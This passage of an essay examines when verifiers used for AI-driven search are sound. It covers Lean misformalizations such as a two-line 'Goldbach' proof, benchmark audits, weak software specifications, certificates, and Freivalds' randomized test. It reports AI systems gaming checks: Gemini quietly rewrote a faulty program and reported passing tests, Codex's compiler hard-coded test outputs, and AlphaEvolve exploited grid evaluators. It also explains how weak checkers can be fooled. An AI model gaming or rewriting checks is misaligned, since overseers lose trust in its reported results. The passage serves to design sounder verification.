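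The Collatz disproof is the nearest precedent, and it supports Thomas's position. Three days passed between its publication and the bug report, but Max concedes that everyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell it was cheating. Reviewers also had reason to be suspicious of a Collatz disproof, and Kumar had no reason to hide the trick well. An exploit buried in a plausible proof of millions of lines would be much harder to catch, and this is one of the scenarios that worry Thomas.

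Reviewers are already behind on checking AI-written proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) noted that in many cases nobody had systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs.

The verified kernels released after the bet improve Thomas's chances, but only against bugs in Lean. Max can also win with a correct proof of a subtly wrong statement, and no kernel can detect that. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) includes a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, written as a test. In December, all six kernel checks on Comparator's public website accepted it.

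## Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Someone has to write the formal statement that a proof checker uses, usually by translating a problem from ordinary mathematical language. Researchers call an unfaithful translation a misformalization, and a search can find a valid proof of the mistranslated statement without solving the original problem.

### A two-line proof of "Goldbach's conjecture"

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone translating it into Lean might write that subtracting the two primes from the number leaves zero:

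```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n - p - q = 0 := by
```

With ordinary integers, this would be the same claim. But `ℕ` stands for the natural numbers, which include no negative numbers, so Lean replaces a negative result with 0. In Lean, then, 2 − 3 = 0. For n = 100, the primes 101 and 2 satisfy the statement, because 100 − 101 gives 0 and 0 − 2 gives 0 again. The same trick works for every n, so the whole proof takes two lines:

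```
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hprime⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes n
  exact ⟨p, 2, hprime, Nat.prime_two, by omega⟩
```

The proof's first line finds a prime p at least as large as n, and the second pairs it with 2. Neither line uses the assumption that n is even. Changing the statement to require n = p + q would restore Goldbach's conjecture.

Lean works this way because its functions have to return a value for every input, which is also why its mathematical library sets both 2/0 and the square root of −1 to 0. These conventions are harmless in a theorem that excludes such inputs, for example by assuming that a divisor isn't zero.

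Truncated subtraction can also make a true statement false. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems. The problem compares the set of numbers a² + 1 with the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b. The first set is 2, 5, 10, 17, … and the second is 1, 2, 5, 10, …, so the second contains the first. In Lean, however, b = 1, 2 and 3 all give 5, because the negative value of b² − 4b becomes 0. The second set then starts at 5 and lies inside the first, so the formal theorem is false.

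### Contradictions, definitions and missing conditions

If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, a prover can derive any conclusion from them. Such a theorem is vacuous, meaning it is true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions.

An early version of the CombiBench benchmark contained a vacuous theorem about an infinite sequence of letters that repeats with smallest period N. The Lean statement assumed that no number smaller than N was a period. But shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period smaller than N, which contradicts the assumption. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce a model's proof that derives this contradiction without doing any combinatorics. Requiring periods to be positive fixes the statement.

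The table lists other flaws. The first comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open problems. The others come from the benchmarks that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined.

| Intended meaning | What the formal version did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A polynomial whose coefficients are all odd | Also required odd coefficients above the polynomial's degree, where they are all 0 | No polynomial qualifies |
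| A group with 312 elements has a certain kind of subgroup for some prime p that divides 312 | Did not require p to be prime or to divide 312 | Choosing p = 1 gives a trivial proof |
| The midpoints between 997 points include at least 1,991 different points | Allowed the 997 points to coincide | The statement is false |
| Prove an inequality about triangles and say when the two sides are equal | Asked only for the inequality | A proof does half the work |

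Contributors to the DeepMind collection have fixed 291 misformalizations. About 48% misrepresented the source, for instance by dropping a condition, and 35% involved a subtlety of Lean such as truncated subtraction. In another 13%, the source itself left a convention unstated or contained a mistake.

### What the 4,833 findings measure

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues as evidence that verifier error also occurs in formal proof. The audit used automatic checks on five benchmarks and produced 4,833 findings. Programs could prove 398 of them.

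Most of the checker's findings are warnings. When a statement contains a − b, for example, the checker tries to prove from the theorem's assumptions that b is no larger than a. If it fails, it warns of a possible truncation, although b may still be no larger than a for a reason the checker missed. The researchers labelled 55 warnings from one benchmark by hand and judged 42 to be real problems.

The 398 proven findings also need careful interpretation. Half of them, 199, are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. An axiom asserts a fact without proof, and a prover that finds a useful one in the file can cite it. Another 79 are counterexamples, which are values that make a theorem false. The totals also count some problems several times, because the audit covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks, including seven of miniF2F, so neither total is an error rate. The full version of FormalMath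 had about one proven finding for every 40 problems.

These flaws can raise or lower benchmark scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 problems with proven defects. Two provers had solved none of the original versions, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Repairing weakened statements in another benchmark, ProofNet, lowered the provers' scores.

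A more detailed check of 100 statements from the DeepMind collection found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Four were unprovable, and seven were slightly different but no easier to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those had a trivial proof. The sample contained solved problems and simple test statements, so the rate for open problems may differ.

Even a few weakened statements matter when a search tries many problems, because the search is much more likely to prove them than the faithful ones. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an agent from Google DeepMind solved 9 of the 353 formalized Erdős problems it attempted (about 2.5%). Suppose a collection has 970 faithful statements of open problems and 30 that a flaw has made easy. A prover that solves 2.5% of the faithful statements and all of the flawed ones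 produces about 24 real solutions and 30 proofs of the wrong statement. If it solved 20% of the faithful statements, the flawed ones would account for only 13% of its proofs.

Google DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof system on the whole collection, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the results mainly reveals misformalizations. The collection's maintainers therefore check any proof of an open conjecture by hand before accepting that it settles the problem.

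### Two Erdős problems with unclear statements

In November 2025, Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Erdős Problem 124. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The set 3, 4, 7 qualifies, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of the numbers in such a set.

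The proof was short. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, explained in a discussion (archived as Nguyễn, 2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*) that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which appeared in two problem collections in 1997. The harder one came from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three other mathematicians.

The easier version allows the zeroth power of each chosen number, which is 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the available powers are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. By a known result called Brown's criterion, if such a list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list. The condition on the fractions keeps every entry within that limit. Without the zeroth powers, the list starts at 3 and the criterion no longer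 applies.

Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that nobody noticed the consequence until Aristotle did. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization, but according to Bloom, the weakness was in Erdős's own wording. The Lean statement had a separate flaw, an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The proof therefore answered a question that Erdős had published, perhaps by mistake, and left the harder version open.

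Erdős Problem 728 had a better outcome. The website's statement of the problem was vague, and an AI proof first settled one reading, though no one knew whether Erdős had meant that one. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), mathematicians came to regard the problem as fully resolved by AI, and a literature search found no earlier solution.

*h1* (2026) reports that its prover, also called h1, proved eight targets from the DeepMind collection. Two were graph conjectures whose formal statements had to be corrected before the prover could settle them.

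### Programs that meet a weak specification

Proof checkers can also verify that a program meets its specification for every input, but the specification may leave out something that users need.

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The table adds one requirement at a time and, at each step, gives a wrong program that meets all the requirements so far.

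| Requirement added | Wrong program that still passes |
| --- | --- |
| The output is in order | Returns an empty list |
| The output is as long as the input | Returns a list of zeros |
| Every item in the output comes from the input | Repeats the smallest item |
| Every item in the input appears in the output | Turns 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2 |
| Each item appears as often as it did in the input | None |

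The last specification rules out every wrong output but sets no limit on time or memory, so a program that takes a thousand years to sort a short list would still satisfy it.

A larger example is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, which ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its main theorems guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but it would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. It also doesn't cover how the program should handle a damaged or malicious file.

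Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug, used a Claude agent to look for faults in lean-zip in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the code's verified status wouldn't discourage the agent. The agent ran the program on more than 105 million unusual inputs over about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

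One bug was in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved any theorems. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program asked for a block of nearly 2⁶⁴ bytes, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own records. The total exceeded the largest number it could store and wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved a tiny block, and the program could then write far past the end of it.

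Proofs about lean-zip assume that the runtime works, so they could not have exposed the second bug. The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but the proofs may be only part of the reason for it. Many of the agent's tools check for memory errors, which Lean's design largely prevents even in unverified programs.

Earlier studies of verified software written by people found a similar pattern. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Most were in code that connected the verified parts to the network or the file system, but some were in the specifications. Gopinathan also cites a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, which found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes.

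An AI system can also change the program it has to check. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes asking an early version of Gemini to write tests for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini corrected the program while writing the tests, ran them on the corrected version and reported that they passed. A proof about a rewritten program would be just as useless to someone who wanted to run the original.

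### When people can check the statement

A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line of Lean, but Anthropic's formal proof of it runs to millions of lines. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) therefore proposes that a person check the statement while the verifier checks the proof.

Having experts read the formal statement works well for famous problems about familiar objects, since many experts can agree on what it should say. Nobody has to understand the proof, which removes most of the work. But a short statement may depend on long definitions, which readers also have to check. A one-line theorem about polynomials with odd coefficients would look right even if no polynomial met the definition, as happened in the DeepMind collection.

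Formal statements of routine results are harder to check than those of famous ones. In the discussion archived as Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Timothy Chow pointed out that an average referee would struggle to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a paper, even with a cooperative author.

For software, the specification can become very long. Someone who wants a guarantee about a reactor's control program may have to describe the compiler, the chip and the physics of the reactor. Each addition makes the guarantee more relevant, but it creates more places for mistakes and more for people to review, and in the extreme case the specification is as hard to read as the program.

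The division of labour also breaks down if one AI system writes both the statement and the proof. A search could then succeed by choosing an easier statement, just as one that can edit a test suite can pass by weakening the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a training method that automatically translates answers into Lean and accepts only those it can formally prove. Only 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct. Comparator's trusted statement file guards against this if the prover didn't write the file.

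### Testing statements before trusting them

One safeguard is to prove simple facts about a new definition before using it. Anyone who tried to prove that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have discovered that the definition of such polynomials was faulty. In the DeepMind collection, 36.4% of the statements are tests of this kind or basic facts about definitions. Such tests reveal an error only if someone thinks to include a case that it affects.

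Provers can also try to disprove a statement, or derive a contradiction from its assumptions alone. Trying to disprove the theorem about 997 points exposes its flaw, since all the points could coincide, and deriving a contradiction exposes the inconsistent assumptions about periods. Neither method would catch the faulty Goldbach theorem, which is true and has consistent assumptions. Its proof, however, is suspiciously short and never uses the fact that n is even. Trying to prove a statement is therefore a useful test even when nobody expects to solve the real problem.

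Language models can compare a formal statement with the original text, but they raise many false alarms. In tests by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the labelled errors, but only 30% of its warnings were correct. A person still has to check the warnings, but this takes less reading than a full review.

Another safeguard is to settle the statement before anyone has a proof, so that the search can't influence its wording. In 2026, researchers announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. A formal proof then confirmed it, using a statement already in the DeepMind collection. OpenAI likewise used the collection's existing statement for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and changed only technical details such as notation.

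Another check is to have two people formalize the problem separately and have a prover try to show that their versions are equivalent. If one had written n − p − q = 0 for Goldbach's conjecture and the other n = p + q, proving the equivalence would amount to proving the conjecture, so the prover would probably fail and someone would look into the difference. But two careful translations can agree and still be wrong if their shared source is faulty. Repeated attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 led mathematicians to correct the original question, which had left out several necessary conditions.

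## Tasks whose answers can be checked soundly

Some problems require only an object with a stated property, such as a divisor of a given number or a delivery route shorter than 400 kilometres. Computer scientists call such an object a witness, because anyone who has it can confirm that one exists. The specification often fits on a line or two, and checking a witness against it takes only ordinary arithmetic. A designer can then come close to meeting all three conditions for a safe search: a sound verifier, an empty specification gap, and a search that cannot alter the verifier or read its secrets.

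### Factors that multiply back

In 1991, RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered prizes for finding the primes. Stephen Weis factored one of them, RSA-896, with Claude on September 19, 2026. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or the computing one graphics processor does in 30 years.

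*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit factors. A computer can multiply the factors in far less than a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the factors. When Eric Lu announced a factor of RSA-260, another number on the list, it was just as easy to confirm, even though Scientific American reported that Lu had revealed almost nothing about the method beyond a remark, possibly a joke, about paper and pencil.

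Even this checker has to require that both factors be greater than 1, or a search could return 1 and RSA-896 itself. It also has to compare every digit of the product. A checker that compared only the last three would accept 17 and 23, whose product is 391. Ordinary computer integers can cause the same error, because many programming languages keep only the last 64 binary digits of a product.

### Checking the Jacobian counterexample

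The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture can also be checked without other evidence. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to calculate new coordinates for each point in a space. In three dimensions, such a map has nine rates of change, one for each pairing of an output with an input. The Jacobian determinant combines them into one number. If that number isn't zero at a point, the map doesn't fold or crush the space around it. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first.

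Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a map that breaks this rule with the help of Claude Fable 5. Alpöge posted it on the social network X on July 20, 2026, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

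This map cannot be reversed, because it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), and nothing in that result shows which point it came from.

| Point | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

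It remains to show that the determinant is constant. Algebra software can do this directly, but a substitution makes it manageable by hand. Where x is not zero, let u = 1 + xy and s = 2 − 3xy − x²z. The map then becomes

f₁ = (u + u² − su³)/x², f₂ = (2 + 4u − 3su²)/x, f₃ = sx.

With x, u and s as the inputs, the determinant is 2/x³. The change of inputs from x, y and z to x, u and s has determinant −x³, so the determinant of the original map is (2/x³)(−x³) = −2. It is also −2 where x is zero, because the determinant is a polynomial and therefore continuous.

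A checker has to do this algebra in full. If it calculated the determinant only at sample points, a search could exploit the gaps between them, as AlphaEvolve did with grid-based evaluators.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of a map of this degree could have about 1,300 non-constant coefficients, all of which must be zero. He therefore considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the example.

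The check is complete as well as sound. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) cites a theorem that any polynomial map that never sends two points to the same place has a polynomial inverse, so every counterexample must have a pair of points like those in the table. The same map also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, since one can add coordinates and leave them unchanged. The two-dimensional case remains open, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

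The formula alone doesn't explain why the conjecture fails. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that one can check the result but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". For someone who wants that explanation, the formula falls in the specification gap. Tao's post gives much of the explanation. The map is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be written as such a product in three ways, depending on which factor is the linear one, so the map sends three points to the same place.

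### Certificates for harder claims

Many answers don't include the evidence needed to check them. Suppose an organizer wants to split a group into two teams so that no two rivals are on the same team. If a program finds a split, the organizer can check it by looking at each pair of rivals. But if the program only reports that no split exists, the organizer can't confirm this from the report alone.

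The program could support its answer with a ring of five people, each a rival of the next and the last a rival of the first. Teams have to alternate around the ring, so the fifth person ends up on the same team as the first, who is a rival. Any ring with an odd number of people works the same way. Such a ring is a certificate, meaning extra data that lets a simple program confirm an answer.

In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues use this problem to introduce programs that output a certificate with every answer. They know of more than 100 such algorithms. A user has to understand why an odd ring rules out a split, but not why every group that can't be split contains an odd ring, or how the program found one. A bug in the program can at worst stop it from producing a valid certificate.

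#### Proving that an answer is the best possible

A certificate can even show that no better answer exists. Suppose ten people need partners for a game, and only people who know each other can pair up. Ana knows everyone. The other nine form three groups of three, and each of them knows only Ana and the two others in their group. A program finds four pairs, one within each group and one that joins Ana with a leftover person. Ten people could in principle make five pairs, so the user may wonder whether four is the maximum.

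The certificate labels Ana 1, everyone in the first group 2, everyone in the second 3 and everyone in the third 4. Whenever two people know each other, either one of them is Ana or they share a label. Ana can be in only one pair, and each group of three can form only one pair among its own members, so no arrangement can have more than 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 pairs.

This method works for any network of acquaintances. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) describes its use in LEDA, a software library. LEDA's developers adopted certificates after an early program wrongly reported that some networks could not be drawn without crossing lines. They thought the checkers were simple enough to be obviously correct, and for several years nobody found an error in the library's network algorithms.

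When researchers later tried to prove the pairing checker correct, they found that it never tested whether the people in each pair knew each other. The program as printed in the paper uses only the number of pairs, so with the labels above it would accept any list of four pairs, even four pairs of strangers. LEDA's own algorithm was designed to find real pairs, so it had no tendency to produce such a list. But for a search rewarded by the checker, such a list would have been the easiest way to pass.

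The researchers' method requires proving that the checker accepts only valid certificates and that a valid certificate guarantees a correct answer. Together, the two proofs establish that the verifier is sound and that there is no specification gap for someone who wants only a correct answer. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) reports that the pairing checker fits on one page. The algorithm that finds the pairs has 330 lines, and the researchers estimated that verifying it would take several person-years. They verified a hand-translated version of the checker, so the proof doesn't cover the C++ program in the library.

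#### Proofs from SAT solvers

SAT solvers are programs that decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. Engineers use them for tasks such as looking for faults in chip designs. If some choice satisfies every condition, the solver returns it, and a program checks it by substituting the values into the conditions. If no choice does, a modern solver can output a proof of this, which a separate program checks line by line.

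Consider four conditions on two statements, a and b:

- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

The proof's first line is "a is true". To check it, the checker assumes a is false. The first condition then requires b to be true and the second requires it to be false, so a must be true. The proof's last line is that no values of a and b satisfy all four conditions. Since a is true, the third condition requires b to be true and the fourth requires it to be false, so the last line is correct.

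A solver may use elaborate guesswork to find its proof, but the checker only follows forced consequences like these. Researchers have written several such checkers and formally proved them correct. The checkers don't verify the translation of the original problem into logical conditions, which can be wrong like any other formal statement.

### Random checks that withstand search

Some checks need much less computation when they use random numbers, but they then usually have some chance of accepting a wrong answer. That chance can have a known limit that holds for every possible wrong answer, and the designer can make the limit as small as necessary, even for a verifier that checks a billion candidates.

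The standard example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 for checking matrix multiplication. A matrix is a square table of numbers, and multiplying two of them by the usual method takes n³ multiplications if each has n rows and n columns. Suppose a search proposes C as the product of A and B. Freivalds' test works as follows:

1. Choose a list r of n random digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
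2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept if the two results are the same.

If C is correct, the results always agree. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the candidate C has (20, 21) as its first row instead.

| r | Result from A and B | Result from the wrong C | Verdict |
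| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (20, 43) | Reject |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (21, 50) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | Accept |

The test accepts any wrong product C with probability at most 1/2. Suppose an entry of C is wrong. With the other digits of r fixed, changing the digit that multiplies this entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results by the size of the error. The difference therefore can't be zero for both values, which are equally likely, so the test accepts for at most one of them.

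With 60 independent rounds, a wrong product passes with probability at most (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. If the verifier draws new digits for every candidate, the chance that any of a billion wrong candidates passes is at most a billion times that, or less than one in a billion. Learning from earlier verdicts doesn't help the search, because the limit applies to every wrong product, however the search found it.

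The test also takes little computation. According to *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017), one round takes about 3n² multiplications. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 60 rounds take 18 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for calculating the product by the usual method. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on verifying language-model computations done on another machine, describes a version for arithmetic modulo a prime p. It draws each entry of r from all p possible values, and a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. With a prime near 2⁶¹, one round gives a stronger guarantee than 60 rounds with zeros and ones.

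#### When the random choices are known

The guarantee disappears if the search knows the digits in advance. In the example, a search that knew r would be (1, 1) could add 1 to one entry in a row and subtract 1 from the other without changing the result of the check. Even with 60 fixed lists, if the matrices have more than 60 columns, some change to a row will always pass all 60 checks, and a search can find it by solving a set of equations. The 2017 paper similarly criticizes an older method because its fixed checksums miss infinitely many patterns of error.

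The verifier must therefore choose its digits after the search has submitted a candidate, and in a way the search can't predict. A random-number generator with a fixed seed would be as bad as a published list. The limit also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, the two results may differ slightly even for a correct product, so the verifier needs a tolerance, which may let small errors through.

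### Why finite tests are different

Freivalds' test checks one finite table, whereas unit tests are used to judge a program on every input it might receive. If the possible inputs are unlimited, no fixed, finite set of tests can be sound for the specification "gives the right output on every input", because a program can store the correct outputs for those tests and return something wrong for every other input. Adding tests only increases the number of outputs it has to store. Codex's C compiler, which returned stored outputs for the visible tests, was close to this extreme.

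Fresh random tests defeat the table but give a weaker guarantee than Freivalds' test. A program that is wrong on 1% of the inputs that the tests draw from passes a single test 99% of the time, but passes 4,139 independent tests with probability below (1/2)⁶⁰. A search that tried a billion such programs would almost certainly find none that passed every test. However, a program that fails on one input in a million would pass all 4,139 tests 99.6% of the time. Such a program would be dangerous if that input were a secret password that opens every account.

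A finite set of tests can be sound when the possible inputs or the possible candidates are limited. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 pairs of inputs, so a program can try them all, provided the circuit's output doesn't depend on earlier inputs. If a candidate must be a polynomial of degree 3 or less, four test points are enough, because two such polynomials that agree at four points are the same. The four-point test is sound only if the verifier enforces that restriction on the candidate.

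Another option is to check each output when someone uses the program. A sorting program may have bugs on some lists, but a simple checker can confirm that a particular output is in order and contains the same items as the input. McConnell and colleagues similarly note that certificates let a user test a program on every input it receives, without knowing the right answer beforehand. A lookup table then fails the check on the first list it hasn't stored, so the user may be left without an answer but doesn't accept a wrong one.

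### Good answers and best answers

A program can quickly confirm that a delivery route visits all its stops and is 400 kilometres long, but confirming that no shorter route exists can be much harder. Unlike the pairing problem, the shortest-route problem has no known type of certificate that is short for every map. Similarly, a checker can establish that the 593 spheres in AlphaEvolve's 11-dimensional arrangement fit, but not that 594 would be impossible.

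A search can still be safe here if the user asks for something that can be checked soundly, such as a route of at most 400 kilometres. If the search later finds a shorter route, that route replaces the old one. If another program proves that every route is at least 392 kilometres long, the user also knows that a 400-kilometre route is at most about 2% longer than the shortest.

The map may also contain errors. If it lists a 12-kilometre road as 2 kilometres long, a search for short routes will tend to use that road. The arithmetic is correct, but the actual route is longer than reported. All calculations about the physical world depend on data that the verifier doesn't check.

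### Goals that no program can fully specify

For most practical goals, nobody can write a specification that captures everything they want. A program can check that a letter has fewer than 300 words and mentions the right dates, but not that it will comfort a grieving friend. Safety is difficult to specify because it requires avoiding harms that nobody has thought of. A verifier can prove that a robot arm never enters a marked zone, but the proof doesn't protect someone standing outside the zone when the arm drops what it is carrying.

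Claims about the world usually need evidence that a program can't produce by calculation. Suppose a drug search compares 1,000 useless treatments with a placebo, using a statistical test that each has a 5% chance of passing. About 50 will pass by chance, and the search will select them even if the program calculates every result correctly.

A new trial works somewhat like new random digits in Freivalds' test. If researchers choose one treatment and then test it on new patients, a useless treatment again has only a 5% chance of passing, however many others the search discarded. More trials can reduce that chance. But they provide little evidence about patients unlike those in the trials, or about side effects that take decades to appear.

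For each task, the table's third column lists what has to be true for the check to work. The last column lists what a search could exploit if that condition fails, or if the user wants more than the check establishes.

| Task | What the verifier checks | What the user assumes | What search could still exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor a number | Both factors exceed 1 and multiply to the number | Exact arithmetic | Nothing, if the user wants only the factors |
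| Refute the Jacobian conjecture | The determinant is a nonzero constant, and two points have the same image | Exact algebra | Nothing about the result's truth, but the map may explain little |
| Find the most pairs of acquaintances | The pairs are allowed, and the labels prove that no more are possible | A correct checker and an accurate list of who knows whom | A missing test, as in LEDA's checker |
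| Show that logical conditions conflict | Every line of the solver's proof | A correct checker and a faithful translation into logic | Errors in the translation |
| Multiply two matrices | 60 rounds of Freivalds' test | Exact arithmetic, and random digits chosen after submission | Predictable digits |
| Prove a theorem in Lean | Every step of the formal proof | A sound kernel and a faithful statement | Kernel bugs and mistranslated statements |
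| Write a program for unlimited inputs | Outputs on a fixed set of tests | The program behaves as well on other inputs | Special-casing and any bug the tests miss |
| Find a short delivery route | The route visits every stop, and its length is under the limit | Accurate distances | Roads that the map makes too short |
| Find a useful drug | Results in a fixed set of data | The results reflect real effects in future patients | Chance results, and harms that nobody measured |
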